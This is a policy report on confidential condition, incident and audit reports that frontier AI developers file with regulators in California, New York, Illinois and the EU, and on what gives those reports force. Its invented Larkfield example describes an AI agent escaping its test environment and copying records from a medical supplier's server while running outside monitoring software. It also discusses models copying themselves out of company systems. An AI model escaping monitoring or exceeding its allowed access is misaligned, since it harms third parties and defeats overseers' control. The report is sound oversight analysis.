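# Confidential audit reporting by frontier AI developers to regulators, and what gives the reports force

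## What are confidential audit and condition reports, and why do regulators want them?

Confidential audit and condition reports describe to a government how a company that builds advanced AI manages the dangers of its models. The company writes some of them, and outside auditors write others. The public sees a summary, a redacted version, or nothing. California has required some reports like these since January 2026, and New York and Illinois follow in 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to disclose information directly to regulators. The arrangement resembles older ones, especially in banking, where examiners use documents that depositors never see.

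Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but acknowledged that this definition was too loose for a statute. Legislators have since set numerical thresholds, a common one being 10^26 operations, the elementary calculations used to train a model. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

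Most of the reports refer back to a safety framework, the document in which a developer publishes how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches given thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, found that all nine require developers to write and publish such a framework, often with sensitive passages removed. Regulators need other documents to check whether a developer does what it promises in its framework.

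### Condition, audit and incident reports

In a condition report, a developer periodically describes its own state, risks and controls. The name comes from the quarterly Report of Condition and Income that American banks file. In an audit report, someone independent of the developer judges whether the developer meets a stated law, standard or commitment. An incident report is a notice to government that a defined safety event has happened, and it is due within a set time.

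Illinois requires all three in one statute, SB 315. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Annual independent audits are required from 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

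A year at an invented company, Larkfield, shows how the documents differ. In January Larkfield publishes its safety framework, promising among other things that monitoring software will watch every AI agent it runs internally (an agent is a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) and halt any agent that tries to access systems outside its task. In March Larkfield files a condition report with the state, listing the models its staff use, the tests those models went through, management's estimate of the risks and the controls in place. Larkfield states in this report that monitoring covers all agents, and repeats the statement in its June report.

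On 11 August an agent gets out of its test environment and copies records from a medical supplier's server. Larkfield notices the next morning and on 14 August files a two-page incident report giving the time, the victim, the suspected cause and the steps taken so far. In November the auditor, having read the server logs and interviewed engineers, reports that one research group, with about a fifth of the company's agents, has worked outside the monitoring system since February. The March and June reports were therefore wrong. The state gets the full audit report, and the public gets a page and a half that omits how the agents escaped monitoring.

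Larkfield's condition reports covered the whole company but relied on its own account. The incident report came quickly but covered only one event. Only the audit checked a claim against the records, and it arrived nine months after the gap opened.

### Why published material is not enough

Frontier developers already publish "system cards" or "model cards" that describe a new model's abilities and test results. California's SB 53 requires public transparency reports, and developers can use these cards to meet that requirement if they contain the required information (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

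In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone is not enough. Readers of a published test result rarely know the exact test conditions, and they cannot tell whether the result applies to other uses or whether the company softened or withheld a bad one. Some risks also come from outside the products the public can try, such as models a company uses only internally, weak security and careless management decisions. In the invented case, Larkfield's promise about monitoring was public all year, but reading it would not have revealed that a research group ignored it.

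Several of these authors work for organizations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. They are still right on the central point that nobody outside a company can check a figure if the company keeps the test conditions to itself.

Legislators also want the information because they do not yet know what to legislate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may entrench the wrong measures, while late ones leave people exposed. California responds by letting the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues,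 2024) gives early drafts of the EU's AI Act as an example of what regulators can miss without such a channel. The drafts contained nothing on foundation models, the broad class that includes every frontier model. Aviation regulators, by comparison, can inspect new aircraft technology in depth, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products.

### Why the reports are confidential

These arguments support giving regulators more information, but withholding some of it from everyone else needs a separate justification. The usual reasons are to protect trade secrets and security-sensitive detail and to encourage candour, and some are stronger than others.

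Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for confidentiality. A report that describes a model's design, training data and methods would be valuable to a competitor. But this is a much stronger reason to remove passages than to withhold whole documents. Kolt and colleagues propose a graded scheme in which only the government receives details of how a developer builds its models, while information on risks and safeguards also goes to other developers and independent experts. An incident report under their scheme would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

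The case for secrecy is stronger for security-sensitive details, because the most useful facts are often the most dangerous to reveal. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report known vulnerabilities in the software they use for training, the physical locations of data centres, and evidence of whether a model can tell a user which biological agents are most hazardous and easiest to get. Publishing this information or storing it carelessly would help attackers, so they propose that any agency receiving the reports must be able to protect sensitive information.

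The least tangible reason for confidentiality is candour. A company that expects its words to reach journalists, rivals or claimants' lawyers will write less. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. California's SB 53 takes some account of these risks by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill digest at Plural Policy.

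Keeping a report from the public does not remove a developer's fear of the regulator, though. To address this, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in the final report of its AI inquiry that regulators should not be able to base penalties on what companies must tell certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties where appropriate. Kolt and colleagues likewise pair legal protection for developers that report with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. This combination makes it safer for a developer to admit a failure than to hide it, which seems right. However, nobody can count the admissions companies would have made under other rules, and it is hard to tell whether companies that ask for confidentiality in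 the name of candour simply want to avoid embarrassment.

### What gives a report force

Force here means how much a report changes what the developer does, through penalties, orders, withheld permission or other consequences. Even a long and truthful report may have no force. To have force, a report must pass five steps.

1. It is compulsory. A developer with a free choice can stay silent when the news is bad. Even a willing one may hesitate to expose itself unless its competitors must do the same.
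2. It is accurate. Mistakes may be honest or deliberate, and a true statement can also expire: Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.
3. Someone competent reads it. The reader needs enough technical knowledge to see what a test result implies and what the report leaves out. Kolt and colleagues doubt that one agency can do this for every subject, and suggest sending cyber and biological material to specialists.
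4. The reader can act. This takes staff and money as well as legal authority, and a remedy that fits the problem.
5. The developer expects the reader to act. Wide powers that an agency never uses give a company little reason to change course.

Suppose Larkfield's June report had been truthful and had admitted that a fifth of its agents were running without monitoring. A failure at any one later step could still be enough to leave those agents running. The official who receives the report might check only that it arrived on time. An engineer at the agency might read it and be alarmed, but the law might let her fine a company only for filing late. Even if she had the power to order the agents shut off, Larkfield's managers might well bet that she wouldn't use it if the agency had never issued such an order.

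A government can compel reports without a statute. If it controls something a developer badly wants, such as permission to release a model, it may obtain reports that are formally voluntary. A report can also do some good before any outsider reads it, because a manager who must sign a statement about monitoring has a reason to ask whether the statement is true. The strength of that reason depends largely on whether she thinks anyone will check.

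### Origins, and the position in December 2026

The idea took shape in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulation of frontier models needed safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators "visibility" into development, and a way to secure compliance. To secure compliance, they considered giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations, or requiring a licence to release, and perhaps to develop, a model. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and OpenAI publicly advocated licences that year, according to CSIS.

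In October 2023 President Biden issued executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require continuing reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with potential military or criminal uses. The companies had to report their current and planned training activities and how they protected them, as well as who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how securely. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could help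 with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself. The interim threshold for reporting on a model was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

On paper, the order completed the first of the five steps, but it did less for the others. Kolt and colleagues, writing while it was in effect, observed that it did not specify the reports' precise content or form. Its reporting section also gave the government no power to stop a release based on their contents. Their 2024 proposal tried to fill in the missing parts with lists of what to report, criteria for the agencies that would receive the reports, and separate designs for voluntary and compulsory schemes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS traces the training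 compute thresholds in the American state bills back to it.

Congress has not replaced it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover audits and incident reporting, but its text was still being revised, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Tam, *United States*). The accord's six signatories have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

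European enforcement against general-purpose models starts on 2 August 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*. The Australian government announced in November that it would legislate, without yet giving a draft law or a start date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Dates | Source |
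|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Since January 2026 | The Paypers |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Mills |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet effective | 1 January 2027 | The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet effective | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
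| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Broadband Breakfast |
| Australian AI Standards | Proposed | Announced 10 November 2026 | Piper Alderman |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary | Applies to signatories | CSIS |
| US executive order on pre-release access to models | Voluntary | June 2026 | CSIS |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Auditor by 31 December 2026; internal-control standards by 31 January 2027 | Sputnik |

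## What must developers report about themselves?

American state laws require only a brief report on a developer's condition and let the developer decide almost all of its contents. Large developers already send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own use of their models, and New York and Illinois will receive the same kind of summary from January 2027. The EU's Model Report is far more detailed, but it covers models that a developer is about to release, and only signatories of the Code of Practice have agreed to write it. A proposal published by an American advocacy group in August 2026 would require developers to report the same figures every quarter, which none of these rules does.

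### California

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers owe the state a condition report, so a company with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would not owe one.

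A single sentence of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must send this summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies to the office in writing.

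Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A developer could therefore leave out a model that leaks customer records if nobody expects damage on that scale.

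The summaries matter because they cover models that the law's public documents don't. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff and agents use, so the internal-use summary is the only regular filing the state gets about that model.

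The wording leaves the developer a good deal of room, though, because it requires summaries of assessments without setting how often the developer must carry out an assessment. Other parts of the law fill some of this gap. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, and the developer must comply with its framework. But the developer writes the framework, so if Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, promised one assessment a year, it could argue that it had nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters.

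The developer also controls the timetable. Under the statute, an alternative schedule must be reasonable and the developer must communicate it to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to agree to it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies from the testing organisation METR, describes the schedule as one "arranged with" the office, which implies a stricter requirement than the statute contains.

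The law prescribes no headings, measures or methods for these reports. By contrast, an incident report must include four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for developers' public disclosures either, and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. This is odd, because the legislature criticized voluntary reporting as inconsistent in its findings and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

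Suppose Larkfield's March summary reads: "We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use under part 4 of our framework. We found the risk low and our controls adequate." The statute leaves open whether a two-sentence summary is enough. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements would prohibit Larkfield's managers from calling the controls adequate if they knew that a fifth of the company's agents ran without monitoring. But if they reasonably and honestly believed that monitoring covered every agent, a good-faith exception would apply, and the false summary would not be a violation.

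The law also does not require anyone to read the internal-use summaries, although the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows the office and the attorney general to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The office therefore lacks clear authority to show the summaries, which cover AI agents and weapons risks, to specialists elsewhere in government.

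### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definitions of a large developer and of catastrophic risk match California's, as does the basic duty to summarise assessments of internal use every three months.

Unlike in California, the summaries go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the act, requires a developer that wants a different schedule to get the office's agreement. The office may pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who brings the cases. Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares, so its budget does not depend entirely on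 the state's general funds. As in California, though, the duty to review covers incident reports but not the summaries.

New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
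- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
- its owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with at least 5 per cent now or in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one everyone with at least 50 per cent;
- three contacts, the first of whom answers the office's inquiries.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. None of the listed items concerns the safety of a model. Registration gives officials a contact, which is useful during an incident, but a company could meet every requirement without monitoring its agents at all. But the office decides the form of the statement, can require information beyond the listed items, and has authority to make rules. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to decide what a developer's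 filing must contain.

Illinois combines the two models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, requires developers to send internal-use summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies and reports to both the agency and the attorney general, "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by ...". That phrase could mean that the agency must approve the schedule or only the updates. The disclosure statement resembles New York's, but developers renew it annually. The earlier, engrossed text of the bill required the agency to publish a list of the developers that had filed.

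From 1 January 2027, a large developer needs a disclosure statement to operate in Illinois. The framework and audit duties begin a year later. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in the same section as those two duties but has no start date of its own, so it appears to begin when the act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois could therefore receive summaries for a year from companies it does not yet require to have a framework. This may make little practical difference, since California already requires a framework from the same companies.

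### What the filings so far are worth

By December 2026, a large developer on California's default schedule should have sent the state three or four internal-use summaries. Their quality is largely unknown because they are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual reports that California agencies must produce from January 2027 cover incidents and whistleblowers' reports but not these summaries. Unless a developer releases its own, outsiders cannot tell whether the state received detailed test results or only brief, general assurances.

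New York may do slightly better. Starting in January 2028, its office must produce an annual report that includes anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use the report to comment on the quality of the summaries, though it does not have to.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU asks for more than the American laws do and specifies it in much greater detail. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, according to Kodama and Chen. Companies can follow the Code to comply with the AI Act. The Act's safety duties apply to any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American laws, and the Act has no revenue test.

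Under the Code's seventh commitment, a signatory writes a Model Report before placing a model on the EU market and gives the European Commission's AI Office access to the report by the time of release. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report in the meantime.

The signatory starts the report by describing the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how it trained the model and on what data, and how the model differs in these respects from its other models. The signatory also describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It lists the versions it will offer and explains how it intends the model to behave, including which requests the model should refuse.

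The report must then analyse four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. The signatory must explain how it identified and analysed each risk, which assumptions it made, what remains uncertain and what its tests found. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to establish a failure rate, but they let an engineer at the AI Office see whether a test of hacking ability involved real software or a toy puzzle.

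The most valuable field is probably the justification for accepting the risk. The signatory must argue that the remaining risks are acceptable, say how much safety margin it has allowed, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail. It also records how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. A developer might write that the risk of biological misuse is acceptable because its filters block dangerous answers, and that this would no longer hold if users could regularly get round the filters. That gives the AI Office a specific claim to check six months later, which a bare statement that the risk is low would not.

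The signatory describes the safeguards it has put in place and their limits. The security part depends on a goal the company sets for itself, which names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep away from the model. Kodama and Chen explain that the goal must cover at least insiders, including a model that copies itself out of the company's systems, and outsiders who do not work for a state. A company need not promise to withstand a foreign intelligence service, so two signatories can both report meeting their goals while offering very different protection.

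The signatory attaches any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or explains why it used none. The Code expects independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Evaluators should get enough time (the recommended minimum is 20 business days before release) and enough access, which may include the model's internal activations, its written chains of reasoning and a version with most safeguards removed, where security allows. They evaluate the model and do not audit whether the company kept its promises.

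A signatory must update its report when it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because new tools or further training have made the model materially more capable. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. It should give the AI Office the updated report within five business days.

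On paper, a Model Report is a far better condition report than anything the American states require. But a company does not need one for an internal model until it decides to put that model on the market. Signatories also set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. As with California's summaries, the public has little basis for judging what companies have submitted, because the full reports go to the AI Office, which started enforcement only in August 2026.

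Meta has declined to sign the Code. It and any other non-signatory must show the Commission that they have "alternative adequate means" of complying with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. For each safeguard or test in the Code, Meta would show that it does the same thing or explain why something else works as well. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for access to their models and for information, including details of changes throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A company that refuses the Code avoids the standard report, so officials must assess a document whose structure the company chose.

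### Quarterly figures on automated research

All these documents rely heavily on prose. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a filing built around numbers. The blueprint is not a bill. The filing would cover only the automation of AI research and development, meaning how much of the work of building new models the developer has handed to its existing ones.

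ARI singles out automated AI research for three reasons. First, faster research could speed up every other danger, including hacking and weapons, until capabilities advance faster than the government can set and check standards. Second, people tend to review less of the work as automation grows, which makes reporting harder to set up later. Third, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will accelerate sharply or stall, and much of the evidence is held by companies with commercial reasons to keep it private.

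The scheme would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A spending test suits this purpose better than the states' revenue test because a laboratory can automate its research long before it has anything to sell.

ARI models its plan on the reporting system for American public companies. These companies file a Form 10-Q with the Securities and Exchange Commission after each of the first three quarters of their financial year, giving their accounts and describing their business. When something important happens in between, such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive, they file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Under ARI's plan, a developer would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in automation.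 10-Qs and 8-Ks are public, but the developers' filings would be confidential, apart from summaries in one category, on safety, evaluation and oversight.

The filings would have four categories of work, fixed by statute, and regulators would write the measurement rules. ARI puts two measures at the centre:

- the share of computing power in each category that goes to autonomous work;
- the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines.

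Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work was worth, but only as a supplement. They would also report whether human oversight was meaningful. To judge this, ARI asks whether people can and do intervene before an AI's work enters the wider research process, whether the work arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to check each action properly, whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe, and whether review procedures keep people in real control of autonomous decisions.

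### A sample filing

Larkfield might file the following report for April to June. All the figures are invented. The first three categories are also invented, because the blueprint names only the safety category.

| Category of work | Share of compute used autonomously, January–March | Share, April–June | Autonomous outputs, April–June | Examined by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40% | 55% | 120,000 | 6,000 (5%) |
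| Running experiments | 20% | 30% | 8,000 | 1,200 (15%) |
| Planning research | 5% | 8% | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 15% | 35% | 4,000 | 400 (10%) |

The last row should worry an official. Larkfield's models now do much more of the work of testing Larkfield's models, and people check one result in ten. Two employees each checked 200 outputs over about 65 working days, or roughly three a day. Larkfield would need 20 people to check all 4,000 at that pace. By ARI's test, there is now too much work for the supervisors to check each action, regardless of what Larkfield writes about its commitment to oversight.

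The official should not have to wait for the quarterly report in July to learn of a material change. Suppose Larkfield discovers on a Tuesday in May that the autonomous share of its safety work has doubled since March. If that change is material, Larkfield must send a short filing by the following Monday. The filing would give the new share and name any response in Larkfield's safety framework that the change had triggered, perhaps a rule that a second person must approve every test once the share passes 30 per cent. But the blueprint does not define a material change. Without a threshold in the rules, Larkfield could treat the doubling as part of a gradual trend and leave it for the quarterly report.

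Larkfield adds an estimate that its agents did 468,000 hours of researchers' work, equal to about 900 people working full time. The figure is based on guesses about how long each task would have taken a person. If the tasks would have taken half as long, the total falls to 234,000. This is why ARI wants such estimates to be secondary, but they are closer to what the government wants to know, which is how much faster research is going. Compute shares are easier to check against a data centre's records, but they can understate a model's role in the research because planning takes little computing power. A model could choose most of Larkfield's experiments while the planning row still showed 8 per cent.

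Even the checkable figures depend on definitions. People examined 6,000 of the 120,000 pieces of code, or 5 per cent. If Larkfield bundled its code changes in tens and counted each bundle as one output, it would have 12,000 outputs. If the 6,000 changes that people read were all in different bundles, and a bundle counted as examined when someone had read any part of it, the review rate would rise to 50 per cent without anyone reading more code.

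Compute shares can be skewed in the same way. If autonomous experiments use 300 out of 1,000 units of computing power, their share is 30 per cent. If people then launch a training run that uses another 1,000 units, the share drops to 15 per cent, even though the agents do as much as before.

### What officials can compare

Company accounts are comparable because detailed rules define revenue, debt and profit, and because auditors have long practice in applying them. Nobody has settled what counts as one output of an AI agent, or when its work becomes autonomous. ARI leaves these definitions to regulators, so the value of its scheme would depend on rules that do not yet exist. One useful rule would require a developer that changes a definition to recalculate the previous quarter's figures using the new one, which would immediately expose the bundling trick.

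| Filing | Status, December 2026 | What the rules fix | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California internal-use summary | In force | Subject, default frequency | Contents, methods, any other reasonable schedule |
| New York and Illinois internal-use summaries | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Subject, default frequency | Contents and methods |
| New York and Illinois disclosure statements | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Very little |
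| EU Model Report | Voluntary, as a way to comply with a law in force | Headings, minimum items, updates | Risk thresholds, most test methods, the case for accepting the risk |
| ARI quarterly filing | Proposed | Compute shares, review rates, oversight test | Supplementary estimates |

At present, officials can compare firms reliably only on their registration details, which are the least informative about risk. Model Reports allow a rougher comparison. An official can tell which of two companies gives a more specific justification for accepting cyber risk, but test scores are comparable only if both companies ran the same test under similar conditions. Whether the state summaries can be compared depends mostly on whether firms happen to include similar information.

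Comparing one company's reports over time is somewhat easier, because the company has reasons to reuse its own format. A reader can notice that a sentence about monitoring "all agents" has become one about "agents in high-risk settings", but only by keeping the earlier filings and reading them closely. Current state laws don't require anyone to do this.

Standard figures are limited too, because they cover only what someone thought to ask about. Larkfield's compute shares and review rates could all be correct while one research group worked outside the monitoring system. Reporting the number of agents running and the number monitored, with an explanation of any difference, would probably have revealed this. New York's new office may be able to ask for these numbers without waiting for Congress.

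## What does an independent audit report contain, and who reads it?

An auditor can check a developer's claims against its records, which an official reading a quarterly summary cannot do. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, beginning in 2028. Auditors there will report whether a developer has substantially complied with the state's main safety rules and describe any material failures. However, the developer will keep the full report and send the state the same redacted copy that it publishes. Under a bill in Congress, licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough and send the complete findings to the federal government.

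### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) considers the act very similar to the California and New York laws except for its audit provisions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes those provisions as a significant step beyond the other two laws.

Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Section 10 contains most of the act's safety rules, so the auditor has to find out whether the developer:

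- published a framework covering ten subjects, from danger thresholds to the security of model weights, and followed it;
- reviewed the framework at least once a year and justified any material change within 30 days;
- published a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- sent the state its summaries of the risks from internal use;
- made any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

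The last item applies to Larkfield's March and June reports, in which managers wrongly claimed that monitoring covered every agent. An auditor would have to compare those claims with the server logs and then ask whether the managers had reasonable grounds for making them.

The audit does not cover the act's rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor may still come across an unreported critical safety incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. But the act does not require her to check that the company reported every incident on time.

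The act also sets a date for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have little compliance to examine for some months. The first reports could easily arrive late in 2028 or in 2029.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the act. It may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for a document that would help someone steal a model, but an auditor who cannot copy a server log will struggle to prove later what was in it. Larkfield's auditor needed to interview engineers, but the act mentions only "materials" and gives auditors no express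 right to conduct interviews or inspect running systems.

### What the auditor writes

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor describes each one, explains it, gives the rationale for it and recommends improvements. Larkfield's auditor might write this:

> In its framework, Larkfield promises to run monitoring software on every internal agent. From February to November, about a fifth of the agents ran without it. One research group used a separate computing cluster where nobody had installed the software. The group's manager told us that monitoring slowed experiments by a tenth. We recommend that Larkfield prevent agents from starting on any cluster without monitoring.

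The act does not define substantial compliance. One auditor could reasonably conclude that Larkfield had substantially complied, since it monitored four agents in five and met all its other duties. Another could conclude that it had not, because the unmonitored agents were the ones most likely to cause harm. The description of the deviation is therefore more useful to an official than the overall verdict.

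The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for the rules and enough power to enforce them. This assessment may reveal more than the list of deviations. Suppose Larkfield's head of safety learned about the unmonitored cluster in April and asked the research group to fix it, but had no authority to shut it down. Installing the missing software would solve the immediate problem, but a good auditor would point out that the next manager in a hurry could create another unmonitored cluster.

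The remaining items let a reader judge the audit itself. The auditor lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages such conflicts. She also describes her methods and the kinds of information she reviewed, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. The methods section deserves careful reading, because a finding that "monitoring covered all agents" is much more reliable if the auditor counted agents in the logs than if she asked their managers.

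The act requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established rulebook. The act names no equivalent for AI safety, so in the early years each audit firm will largely decide for itself how many logs to read and how large a gap counts as material.

### What the state receives

Under the act's enrolled text, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. By the same deadline, it must send "a copy of the redacted report" to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. A separate clause lets both offices ask for access to the auditor's report, but only "with redactions". Some law firms have described the state as receiving a redacted report or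 a copy on request. Others have said it receives the full report, which the enrolled text does not support.

Neither route gives the state the full report. The developer keeps it for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

Part of the confusion probably comes from another section of the act, which exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report held by either office from the state's freedom of information law. Read alone, this suggests that the state routinely receives unredacted reports, but the exemption only covers any that the state happens to have. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or an employee might pass one on as evidence of a violation. The attorney general might also obtain one during a lawsuit, but she would first need enough evidence to sue, and that evidence may be in the redacted passages.

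The developer makes the redactions, and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Larkfield could hardly argue that it had to conceal that a deviation had occurred, but it could argue with some justification that explaining how agents escaped monitoring would help an attacker. The official in Springfield would then learn that Larkfield had broken a promise about monitoring, but not whether the cause was one missing installation or a software flaw that affected every agent. If she asked for access to the report, Larkfield could show her the same redacted page.

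In the version of Larkfield's story told at the start, the state received the full audit report while the public got a page and a half. In Illinois, the public gets much more than that, and the state sees no more of the report than the public does. Unlike the audit report, the internal-use summaries are confidential reports to a regulator, and the developer writes them itself.

The act already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises. The legislature could have let two or three state officials read the full report there under the same restrictions. No extra copy would have left the building, which would have addressed the reasonable concern that an emergency agency may not be able to protect the report.

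The act does not require anyone at the agency to read even the redacted version, because the agency only has to review incident reports. Its annual report, due from January 2029, must include information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so that report could use the audits. At first, though, journalists and researchers may read the audits more closely than the state does.

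### Compliance and adequacy

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader change from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is fair, but the auditor checks only whether a company followed the rules, the most important of which the company wrote itself.

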